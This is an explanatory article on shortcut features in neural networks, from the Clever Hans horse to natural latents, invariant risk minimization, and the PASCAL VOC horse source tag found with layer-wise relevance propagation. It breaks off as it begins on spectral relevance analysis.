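# Shortcut features: when a neural network's internal variables track its dataset rather than the world

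## What it means for a network to represent a feature of its dataset

A neural network is a computer model that adjusts many internal weights until its outputs fit a set of examples, its training data. Every set of examples carries traces of how people gathered it, such as photographers' signatures on pictures, hospital stamps on X-rays, and the effects of software shrinking images to a common size. A network can learn to base its answers on such a trace. Researchers call this a shortcut, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic.

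### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, and he answered von Osten's questions by tapping his hoof. He appeared to add, read, spell, name musical notes and know the calendar. A commission that examined him in September 1904 found no tricks. In *Clever Hans* (1907), Oskar Pfungst reported what happened when he changed the conditions of the performance.

Pfungst first tested whether Hans's answers depended on what the questioner knew. Hans correctly tapped the number on a card in front of him in 8% of the 49 trials in which nobody present could see it, and in 98% of the 42 trials in which the questioner knew it. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the total. Pfungst alternated the two conditions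 so that fatigue could not explain the failures.

Hans therefore needed something from the questioner, and Pfungst used blinders to test whether he needed to see it. Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when the questioner was in view, but only 2 of 35 when the questioner was out of view. Earlier trials with smaller blinders had been inconclusive because Hans strained to look around them, and in about a third of those trials nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner. Some observers took such results as proof that he needed no visual sign.

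Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the expected number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Questioners made both movements without knowing it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the machine-learning literature, describes the cue as the questioner's facial expression, but Pfungst could stop the tapping by moving his head even with his back to the horse.

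In the decisive trials, Pfungst made the head movement on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped fourteen times. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave much the same result. Hans also started tapping when Pfungst merely stooped to write a note, without having asked a question. In von Osten's courtyard, the head movement had always come at the right answer, so no number of successful performances could have shown which of the two Hans was tracking. Pfungst kept the question the same and changed the cue, and Hans's answer changed with it. A good test of a neural network likewise changes the cue while keeping the question the same.

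### Artifacts and shortcut features

A predictor is any trained model that maps observations to predictions or actions, such as one that identifies birds in photographs or one that plays a game. Its training distribution is the probability distribution of inputs and labels in its training data. The environment is the part of the world that the data were meant to represent and where people will use the predictor.

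Suppose someone trains a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. All the waterbird photographs come from one photographer who signs her work, and none of the landbird photographs are signed. The link between signature and waterbird is a dataset artifact, a regularity that comes from how people collected, labelled or processed the data and that is absent or different in the environment.

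A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that is not given directly in the data and that a model uses, or an analyst posits, to explain or predict the data. A natural latent must also make the parts of an observation independent of one another and be recoverable from each part alone. The bird network might contain a latent that is high when a signature is present. If the network's output depends on that latent, the latent is a shortcut feature, which is an internal variable that tracks a dataset artifact and that the model uses. The network would do well on more pictures from the same collection but badly on a friend's snapshot of a duck. Distribution shift is the difference between the training distribution and the data a model is later used on. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats a feature as spurious if its link to the label tends to change under such shifts.

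*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut feature as one that helps on new data drawn from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. The paper illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. People use shape, but the network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters broke the link between position and class.

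Only some unwanted cues are artifacts in this sense. *Navigating Shortcuts* distinguishes correlations that come from how the data was sampled, like the signature, from correlations that exist in the world, like the water behind a waterbird. Whether a network may rely on the water depends on what the user wants from the network. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use "Clever Hans" for predictors that rely on either kind of correlation, including one that recognised boats by the water around them and horses by a copyright mark on the photograph.

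### Watermarks and archives

Watermarks exist whether or not anyone puts them in a dataset. A network's watermark detector can be perfectly accurate on any picture and still mislead the network about the label, because only the association between watermark and label is specific to the training data. Pasting the watermark onto a picture of something else should therefore move the output toward the class that the watermark appeared with in training.

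Other variables have no meaning outside the dataset. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to tell which of three large web collections a picture came from. It was right for 84.7% of pictures it had not seen, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with only about 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, while the people in their user study averaged 45.4%. Networks can also learn the difference without being told where the pictures came from. Liu and He trained another network on the pooled pictures without source labels, froze it, and fitted a single linear layer on top, which identified the collection with 78% accuracy. A photograph taken tomorrow would belong to none of the three collections, but the network would still assign it to one.

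Researchers disagree about what such a variable responds to. Liu and He found that the features their network had learned were somewhat useful for recognising objects, and inferred that they carried information about content. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point instead to image size. The collections differ in their original resolutions, and shrinking every picture to a common size leaves faint traces that depend on its original size. Networks used these traces to separate the collections well even when the images were computer-generated patterns with no content to recognise, which shows that the traces can suffice. Saleknia and Sabokrou also clustered the real pictures by content, using features from a model trained to ignore changes of scale, and the clusters matched the collections at close to chance level. This is weaker evidence, because clustering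 picks out the largest differences among pictures and could miss a small but real difference between collections.

An archive variable becomes a shortcut feature when archives differ in their mix of labels. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could then guess the diagnosis fairly well from that hospital's rate of pneumonia. This didn't work for hospitals outside the training data, because the detector hadn't learned their rates.

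### Tools for looking inside a network

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. We can treat a list of *d* activations as a point in *d*-dimensional space, and a property of the input often corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in that space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys the methods that use this correspondence.

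Attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to an output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap. A simple version measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. A bright patch over a signature is a good reason to suspect that the network relies on the signature, but it does not show how the network processes those pixels. Different attribution methods can also give different scores for the same prediction.

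A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. To look for a signature, a researcher records the activations *h* for pictures with and without one, and fits weights *w* and an offset *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for the signed pictures and negative for the rest. If the probe also works on new pictures, the activations contain information about whether a picture is signed. As a control, the researcher can fit the same probe to random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the network.

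A concept vector is a direction in activation space fitted to examples of a chosen concept. One method averages the activations over examples that have the concept and subtracts the average over examples that lack it. A researcher can then measure how far a new input's activations lie along that direction, or shift the activations along it and observe the output.

Probes and concept vectors find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. It is a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set, so that *h ≈ Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions and most entries of *z* are zero. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries of *z*:

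‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

A larger λ leaves fewer directions active at once. An investigator or another program names each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Those inputs come from the auditing dataset, the data that the investigator runs through the finished model, and this dataset has coincidental patterns of its own. If every picture of a boat in it was taken at sunset, a direction for boats may get the name "sunset", and the investigator will wrongly conclude that the model relies on sunsets.

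Ablation means setting an internal variable to zero, or to its average, and recording how the output changes. This tests whether the network relies on that variable, much as putting blinders on the horse Clever Hans tested whether he relied on seeing his questioner.

### Encoded and used

A network encodes a variable if someone can read it from the activations, and uses the variable if changing it in the activations changes the output. A shortcut feature must be both encoded and used. Studies that test only for encoding are common enough that a literature has developed on the distinction.

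Networks encode much information that they don't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found that models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another encoded linguistic properties that the task did not require. In artificial tasks, probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was distributed in the data as random noise.

Image models show how an encoded trace can come into use. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 networks that turn pictures into lists of numbers for other programs to use. Some of these networks encoded how heavily a picture had been compressed, sharpened or resized, since a linear classifier could tell this from their lists with over 80% accuracy. Ramos and colleagues then changed the pictures' processing but not their content, and had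 a simple classifier name the object by finding the most similar training pictures. Its accuracy rose when a picture's processing matched that of training pictures in the correct class, and fell when it matched that of pictures in other classes. The trace was already in the encoder, and whether it helped or harmed accuracy depended on the data later paired with it.

The most direct way to test whether a network uses a feature is to remove it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a version of this test for language models, which deletes the direction a probe relies on from the activations and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. High probe accuracy was a poor guide to which properties mattered for the model's performance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for directions found by sparse autoencoders. Changing many of the directions that a probe weighted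 heavily altered the probe's output but not the model's behavior, while changing a smaller group altered both.

An unchanged output does not settle the matter either. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may hold the same information in several places, so that its behaviour survives the loss of one copy, and that removal may be incomplete. Pfungst's small blinders failed for the second reason.

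A model may use information that a particular probe fails to find. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, seems to have found cases of this. Probes recovered little about the count from certain middle-layer activations, yet swapping those activations between pictures changed the model's answer. In the final layer, probes recovered the count easily, but swapping activations had no effect on the answer. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) argues that a model cannot use what a probe cannot find, since a computation cannot draw on information that its input lacks. The two papers are compatible because the 2022 argument concerns what some decoder could extract in principle, and the probes in the 2025 study may have been too simple to extract it. The middle-layer activations may also have carried information from which the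 model had yet to compute the count.

Any suspected shortcut feature raises four questions. What does the variable track, stated as narrowly as "a movement of the head" rather than "something about the questioner"? How did the investigators find it, and would their method have found it if they had not already suspected it? What evidence showed that it depended on the dataset, and on the model's training data rather than the investigators' own data? What did it predict about the model's behaviour on untried inputs, as the head movement predicted fourteen taps for three plus four?

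## Why training data alone cannot separate an artifact from a feature of the world

A training set records which cues went with which labels, but not why. If every waterbird photograph carries a signature, the signature and the webbed feet are both reliable signs of a waterbird, and nothing in the photographs shows that the signature would disappear with a different photographer. The Gradient's *Shortcuts* makes the same point about a network that sorted stars from moons by their position, since nothing in its training pictures favoured shape over position.

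Variables that track real things might still have some mathematical property that artifacts lack. The theory of natural latents is a good place to look for such a property, because it is an attempt to identify which internal variables different minds must share.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. The agents make the same predictions about two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, which could be two patches of an image or two stretches of time:

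P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Alice's model) = P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Bob's model)

Two models that predict the same data equally well may still contain completely different latent variables. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), Alice explains a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers equally well with a big, messy neural network. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that knowing the value of Bob's latent would be enough to work out the value of hers.

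Their answer rests on two conditions. The first is mediation, which requires the observables to be independent of each other given the latent Λ:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) · P(*X*₂ | Λ)

A latent that mediates accounts for everything the two observables have in common. The second condition is redundancy, which requires each observable to determine the latent by itself:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

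A latent that meets both conditions is natural. Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, we can measure the temperature from either of two well-separated chunks, and once we know it, the molecules in one chunk give no further information about those in the other.

The central theorem is that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. Suppose Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant. When Λ is fixed, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are also independent. But both equal Λ′, so they always equal each other. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so fixing Λ also fixes Λ′.

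If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so any mediating latent Bob uses must determine it and can be translated into it. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in how the agents label their values. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that if Alice's latent mediates and every mediating latent Bob might use determines it, then it is natural. Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of *X*₁ and also of *X*₂, which is the redundancy condition.

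The theorem also holds approximately. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always match, and on average the second result leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

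### An artifact can be a natural latent

Suppose a dataset combines photographs from two archives, and each archive's software leaves its own trace in every part of its pictures. Let *S* be 0 for pictures from one archive and 1 for pictures from the other. Two patches of a picture are then *X*₁ = (*S*, *N*₁) and *X*₂ = (*S*, *N*₂), where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are everything else in the patches, independent of each other and of *S*. The patches are independent given *S*, so *S* mediates between them. *S* can also be recovered from either patch alone, so it is redundant. *S* is therefore an exact natural latent of the dataset.

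*Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) gives a shared bit with private noise as the standard case of an exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's examples are gases, dice and coins. They don't apply their definition to dataset artifacts, but it can be applied to them without change. Any model that fully explains why the two patches resemble each other must contain *S*, even though *S* means nothing outside the dataset.

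If each patch of a picture reveals both the type of bird and the archive the picture came from, and nothing else connects the patches, the natural latent is the pair of bird type and archive. The theorem identifies this pair only up to a renaming of its four possible values, so it does not separate bird type from archive or determine which of them is a feature of the world.

Adding noise does not make artifacts distinguishable from features of the world. *Two Classical Answers* considers two views of a fair bit, one perfect and one in which a fresh coin flip replaces the bit 1% of the time. These views have no exact natural latent, because no informative function of one always agrees with a function of the other. But the noisy view leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about the original bit, so the bit is very nearly natural. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) finds a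 larger shortfall for some pairs of views with a joint Gaussian distribution, such as two noisy measurements of the same brightness. When the views are almost identical, a latent that fully explains their agreement still contains about half a bit of information that one view alone cannot supply. By this standard, an archive label can be a better natural latent than the brightness of a room.

The guarantee of translation also requires both agents to predict the same observables. A birdwatcher who has never seen the dataset does not expect the corners of a photograph to share an archive's trace, so the theorem gives no reason to expect *S* to match any of her concepts. In a reply to a reader, *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that the result still applies to any part of the world on which two agents' predictions agree, even if they learned from different sources. The birdwatcher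 and the network might share a latent for wing shape, for example. But somebody has to compare the dataset with the environment to find out where their predictions agree.

Two agents whose predictions nearly agree can still have very different natural latents. In an earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth described a channel that takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. The output either copies the input or is random and unrelated to it. Alice is almost certain that it copies the input and Bob that it is random, but each gives the other hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Their predictions therefore differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Yet Alice has a natural latent that carries a million bits, while Bob's carries none.

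A later addition to the post offers a partial fix. A particular natural latent, built by resampling each variable given the others, does stay similar when the distributions are similar, but the proven bound weakens as the number of variables grows. Some readers doubted that a fix was needed. One argued that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment carries little information compared with a brain, yet may rightly change how neuroscientists divide the brain into parts. The same reader suggested that a realistic agent would keep the two hypotheses separate, each with its own latents, and weigh them against each other. Researchers can do the same with a dataset, keeping one model in which a regularity belongs to the world and another in which it belongs to the collection process, but the training data may fit both equally well.

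Another objection is that natural latents are too plentiful. Pictures of dogs have a latent for what all dogs share, but every subset of those pictures, such as the grey, three-legged dogs, has its own latent too. No network could learn them all, and the theory does not predict which ones it will learn. One reply is that we should expect networks to learn latents that span more of the world. What cats have in common recurs in cats everywhere, whereas one cat's genome recurs only in that cat's cells. But a mouse has more use for facts about the cat next door than for facts about cats in general. Breadth also would not distinguish an artifact from a feature of the world, because a trace left by an archive can appear in half a dataset and nowhere else.

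### A mark and a shape

A small calculation shows what a predictor does when an artifact is slightly more reliable than the real feature. Half the pictures in a dataset show waterbirds and half show landbirds. Each picture also has one of two marks, which agrees with the label in 95% of training pictures. Body shape agrees with the label in 90%, since some birds stand at awkward angles. The two cues are independent given the label.

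Write *m* = +1 if the mark points to "waterbird" and −1 if it points to "landbird", and define *s* in the same way for shape. By Bayes' rule, independent pieces of evidence add up on the scale of log-odds:

ln [P(waterbird | *m*, *s*) / P(landbird | *m*, *s*)] = 2.94*m* + 2.20*s*

The weight on the mark is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94, and the weight on the shape is ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.20. Because the mark has the larger weight, the predictor follows it whenever the cues conflict. Shape affects only the predictor's confidence, which is 99.4% when the cues agree and 68% when they conflict. The most accurate possible predictor for this training distribution therefore gives the same answers as one that uses only the mark.

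| Pictures | Accuracy of the best training predictor | Accuracy of shape alone | Pictures in which the cues conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 95% | 90% | 14% |
| Marks random | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Marks reversed | 5% | 90% | 86% |

"Reversed" means that the mark agrees with the label in 5% of pictures. A predictor that used shape alone would do better in both altered settings, but it would score five points lower on any ordinary test set, so a developer choosing by test accuracy would reject it.

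Someone who knows that the predictor follows the mark can forecast, before running a test, that accuracy will drop from 95% to 50% when the marks are random. They can also forecast that the predictor will fail on exactly those pictures whose mark points to the wrong class. With random marks, nine in ten of these failures show birds whose shape points to the right class, whereas someone who knew only the training accuracy might have expected mistakes on the awkwardly posed birds. The last column of the table gives a warning sign that requires no labels. The share of answers with only 68% confidence rises from 14% to 50% with random marks and 86% with reversed marks. But high confidence does not make an answer reliable. With reversed marks, the two cues still agree in 14% of pictures, and on those the predictor is 99.4% confident but right only 32% of the time.

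Real networks depart from this ideal in at least two ways. A large network can memorise the training pictures in which the mark is wrong, and so reach 100% accuracy on its training set while still following the mark on new pictures. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) gives the example of a network trained on pictures of cows, mostly on grass, and camels, mostly on sand. The network learns to classify by background and memorises the exceptions, then misclassifies new pictures of cows on beaches. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2024) finds that whether a network uses a cue depends on both the cue's reliability and its "availability", which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. A network might therefore use a bold mark that is less reliable than shape, or ignore a faint one that is more reliable.

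### Two processes behind one dataset

The calculation assumed that the mark was the artifact, but the training data would look the same if shape were the artifact. Suppose the data combine two equally large collections. In one world, shape agrees with the label in 90% of pictures in both collections, while the mark agrees in 97% of one and 93% of the other. In a second world, the mark agrees in 95% of pictures in both, while shape agrees in 92% of one and 88% of the other. If somebody pools the collections without recording which picture came from which, both worlds yield exactly the same proportions of every combination of mark, shape and label, so nobody could distinguish the worlds from the pooled data, however much there was.

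In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) built a pair of datasets like this from handwritten digits coloured red or green. Each dataset had two collections of pictures. In the first dataset, digit shape had the same relation to the label in both collections, while the reliability of colour varied. In the second, these roles were reversed. Once the collections within each dataset were pooled, the two datasets had the same joint distribution of shape, colour and label. In the test pictures, the cue whose reliability had varied agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

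Ordinary training favoured colour both times, so it scored 14.5% on the test when shape was the stable cue and 80.1% when colour was. EIIL, which tries to infer the separate collections from the pooled data, favoured shape and scored 67.2% and 17.8%. Invariant risk minimization, which received the true division into collections, did reasonably well on both, with 66.4% and 84.7%. EIIL had seemed to solve the problem on the first dataset only because its built-in assumptions happened to suit that dataset.

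Lin and colleagues also prove more generally that, for any pooled distribution of the kind they consider, another process with different stable features could have produced it. A method that succeeds on pooled inputs and labels must therefore use an assumption from outside those data, for instance that the cue a network learns first is the artifact.

### What else a researcher needs to know

One remedy is to label each example with the collection it came from. (The literature on this approach calls each collection an "environment", a different sense of the word from the one used here.) With these labels, we can tell the two possible worlds apart, because only the mark's reliability varies between the bird collections in the first world, and only the shape's varies in the second. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, turns this idea into a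 statistical procedure. It searches for the predictors whose relationship to the target stays the same in every collection, and treats them as the target's causes.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) extends the idea to images and other inputs whose useful features nobody has listed in advance. It learns a representation φ of the input together with a classifier *w* that acts on it. If *R*ᵉ is the prediction error in collection *e*, IRM solves

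minimise Σₑ *R*ᵉ(*w* ∘ φ), subject to *w* being the best classifier on φ in every collection *e*

A representation that included the mark would fail this constraint, because the best weight on the mark would differ between collections. For the usual classification loss and an unrestricted classifier, the constraint means that once we know φ(*X*), a picture's collection gives no further information about its label.

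Lopez-Paz gives a numerical example where collections differ in their noise level *e*. *X*₁ is random with variance *e*², the target *Y* is *X*₁ plus noise of variance *e*², and *X*₂ is *Y* plus noise of variance 1. A regression of *Y* on *X*₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in every collection. A regression on both gives 1/(*e*² + 1) for *X*₁ and *e*²/(*e*² + 1) for *X*₂. At *e* = 3 these are 0.1 and 0.9, and using both inputs cuts the mean squared error from 9 to 0.9, so ordinary training would use both. Applying the same coefficients at *e* = 0.1 gives an error of 0.81, which is 81 times the error of 0.01 from using *X*₁ alone.

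IRM has disappointed in practice. Lopez-Paz, who co-authored the original method, acknowledges that there was limited evidence that it outperformed ordinary training. The exact problem is hard to solve, so most users rely on an approximation called IRMv1. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) finds that IRMv1 does not reliably produce invariance and can still overfit to artifacts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a representation can satisfy the constraint by becoming uninformative, and that an artifact will look invariant if the right factors do not vary across the collections.

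That last problem would remain even with a perfect algorithm. If the same photographer supplied the waterbirds in both collections, her signature is equally reliable in both. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that even unlimited data may fail to identify the stable features if the artifact behaves the same way in every collection. A few very different collections can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. In one class of problems they analyse, doubling the difference between collections cuts the data needed to a quarter. They also construct problems in which exhaustive search would find the stable feature from a moderate amount of data, but any fast algorithm would have to solve another problem that they assume to be intractable. Some failures of invariant training may therefore occur because the search is too hard, even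 when the data are sufficient to identify the stable feature.

The theory of natural latents has a parallel result with the same weakness. According to *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024), if a latent stays natural when the proportions of the distributions in a mixture change, it is approximately natural in each distribution. A reader's comment illustrates this with a dataset in which all the cars and all the apples happen to be red. Redness is then a latent that survives any mixture of the two, so changing the proportion of cars to apples would not reveal that the dataset left out green ones.

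Lopez-Paz concedes that no general method exists for choosing collections that vary the right things. Training a game-playing program on many levels instead of a few adds variety, but the designer still has to decide what should differ between levels.

An experimenter can sometimes create the variation directly. Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher James Woodward's account of an intervention, which changes one variable in such a way that any change in a second variable can only result from the change in the first. For example, the experimenter could put a landbird in front of the waterbird photographer's camera and change nothing else. The body shape in the picture would change but her signature would stay, which shows that the shape depends on the bird and the signature on the photographer. Pasting a signature onto a finished picture is also an intervention, but it tests whether the network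 uses the signature. Editing the bird's shape might change the network's output just as much, and that would not make shape an artifact.

Knowing how people made the dataset can be enough to tell an artifact from a feature of the world, without any experiment. If one photographer took all the waterbird pictures and she signs her work, the signature tracks the photographer, not the bird. More often we know only part of the history, such as the date, place or equipment recorded with each picture. Lin and colleagues propose a method that uses such records to divide pooled data into collections, choosing the division that most clearly reveals unstable cues. It works only if the records are related to changes in the artifact. The dates on the bird photographs would help if the photographer had begun signing her work halfway through the project, but not if she had signed every picture from the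 start.

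## The source tag on horse photographs

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare programs for recognising objects. Its organisers collected the pictures automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr and labelled them with 20 classes, such as horse, boat and aeroplane. About a fifth of the horse pictures have a source tag, a small copyright mark at the bottom, often in the left corner. According to Samek and Müller, neither the organisers nor the contestants noticed the tags for many years.

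Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) reported in *Analyzing Classifiers* that a leading method for classifying these pictures relied on the tag to recognise horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied the case further in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* and added a way to search a whole dataset for such shortcuts.

### Two classifiers with similar scores

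The method was the Fisher vector classifier, an older type of predictor than today's neural networks. It describes small patches of a picture by the directions of the edges in them, and summarises how those patches differ from 256 typical kinds of patch in the training pictures. It makes one summary for the whole picture, one for each of three strips and one for each of four quarters, then joins all eight into one list of numbers. For each class, it multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, it predicts that the class is in the picture.

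Bach and colleagues compared it with a neural network trained first on 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on PASCAL VOC pictures from 2012. They measured average precision, which is 100% if a classifier ranks every picture that contains a class above every picture that does not.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% |
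| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% |
| Aeroplane | 79.1% | 88.1% |
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 60.0% | 72.1% |

These scores did not reveal a problem with horses. When Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the scores of the Fisher vector classifier and the network across all 20 classes, birds, dogs and sheep stood out, but not horses, boats and aeroplanes, the three classes in which they found shortcuts. The largest gap in the table is for sheep, where the Fisher vector classifier relied on the texture of the wool and the network on the animal's outline.

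The test pictures could not expose the fault because they came from the same collection as the training pictures. About a fifth of the horses in the test set had the tag too, so relying on it raised the test score. Lapuschkin and colleagues say the classifier "overfitted" the dataset, but a model that has overfitted in the usual sense does worse on held-out data, which reveals the problem. *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes*, a study of a similar problem in genetics, points out that a misleading cue present in both the training and test sets raises performance on both.

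### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The researchers found the tag by looking at heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that divides a classifier's score among the pixels of the picture. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*.

LRP starts from the score at the output and works backwards one layer at a time. Each neuron holds a share of the score, its relevance, and passes it back to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. If neuron *i* has activation *a*ᵢ and feeds neuron *j* through a weight *w*ᵢⱼ, its contribution is *z*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ, and its relevance is

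*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

The fractions for each neuron *j* add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same in every layer. This is the conservation rule, and it means that the relevances of the pixels add up to the score:

Σₚ *R*ₚ = *f*(*x*)

Suppose a tiny network has three inputs, for the tag, the horse and a tree, and two hidden neurons, A and B. Neuron A receives 6 from the tag and 2 from the horse, so its activation is 8. Neuron B receives 3 from the horse and −1 from the tree, so its activation is 2. The output adds A's activation to half of B's, which gives a score of 9.

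Tracing the 9 backwards, we assign 8 to A and 1 to B, the amounts they contributed. A's relevance of 8 splits into 6 for the tag and 2 for the horse. B's relevance of 1 splits in the ratio 3 to −1, which gives 1.5 to the horse and −0.5 to the tree. The tag ends up with 6, the horse with 3.5 and the tree with −0.5, which add up to 9.

Bach, Binder and colleagues warn that conservation alone does not guarantee that an explanation is unique or meaningful. If we split B's relevance in proportion to the absolute sizes of its inputs, the horse would get 0.75 from B and the tree 0.25. The total would still be 9, but the tree would count as evidence for a horse.

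Relevance can also differ from the effect of removing an input. The two agree in the example because erasing the tag lowers A to 2 and the score from 9 to 3. But if A's activation were capped at 2, the score would be 3 with or without the tag, and LRP would still assign three quarters of A's relevance to the tag.

For the Fisher vector classifier, LRP passes relevance from the weighted sum back to the patches and spreads it evenly over each patch's pixels, so the heatmaps are coarse. Positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel, which would make the denominator tiny and the relevances enormous. *Analyzing Classifiers* adds a constant to keep the denominator away from zero. Total relevance is then no longer exactly conserved, but these heatmaps did best in a test that scrambled the most relevant regions first and measured how fast the classifier's score fell.

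### Removing and adding the tag

On a tagged horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was brightest in the corner with the tag, while the network's was brightest on the horse and rider. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier's score fell below the threshold, so it no longer labelled the picture as a horse. The bright corner disappeared from its heatmap and the rest stayed the same. The network's score and heatmap hardly changed.

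They also did the reverse, pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow that the Fisher vector classifier had correctly labelled as not a horse. The score then rose above the threshold, and the classifier labelled the picture "horse". Nothing else in the picture had changed, so the tag must have changed the label, much as Pfungst's deliberate head movement changed the number of taps from Clever Hans.

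These edits involved only a few pictures. To test the class as a whole, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared each model's recall, the share of horse pictures it recognises, on tagged and untagged pictures. The Fisher vector classifier had considerably higher recall on tagged pictures, while the network's recall was about the same on both. Such comparisons can mislead because the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, both models had higher recall on pictures with show-jumping hurdles, but the network's heatmaps were bright on the horse and the rider's knees and dark on the hurdle. Pictures with hurdles tend to show the horse from the front in mid-jump, and this view, rather than the hurdle, may have helped the network.

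The evidence only partly supports Lapuschkin and colleagues' prediction that the Fisher vector classifier would probably fail to detect horses in the real world. Four-fifths of the horse pictures have no tag, and the classifier could not have reached 80% average precision without recognising many of them. Without the tag, it should miss the horses it recognised only by the tag, and it should tend to report a horse in other pictures that have the tag. Its success on the remaining horses depends on its other cues.

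One likely reason the network ignored the tag and the Fisher vector classifier did not is that the classifier keeps separate summaries for different parts of the picture. A mark that is always in the same corner affects the same part of the classifier's list of numbers, and training can give that part large weights. Another likely reason is that the network had already learned from ImageNet to recognise zebras and sorrel horses, so it had good horse features before it saw any tags. The two models differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot show which reason matters more.

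Neural networks can learn the tag. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) trained one to separate PASCAL VOC horses from ImageNet pictures. The network adds up the values in a heatmap to get its score, so bright regions contribute to the score. In some horse pictures the brightest region was the tag, and in others it was bars or fences.

### Spectral relevance analysis

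A single heatmap can reveal a shortcut but cannot rule one out, because the model may use a different cue on another picture. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives this as the reason for looking at many heatmaps together. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of a whole class into groups.

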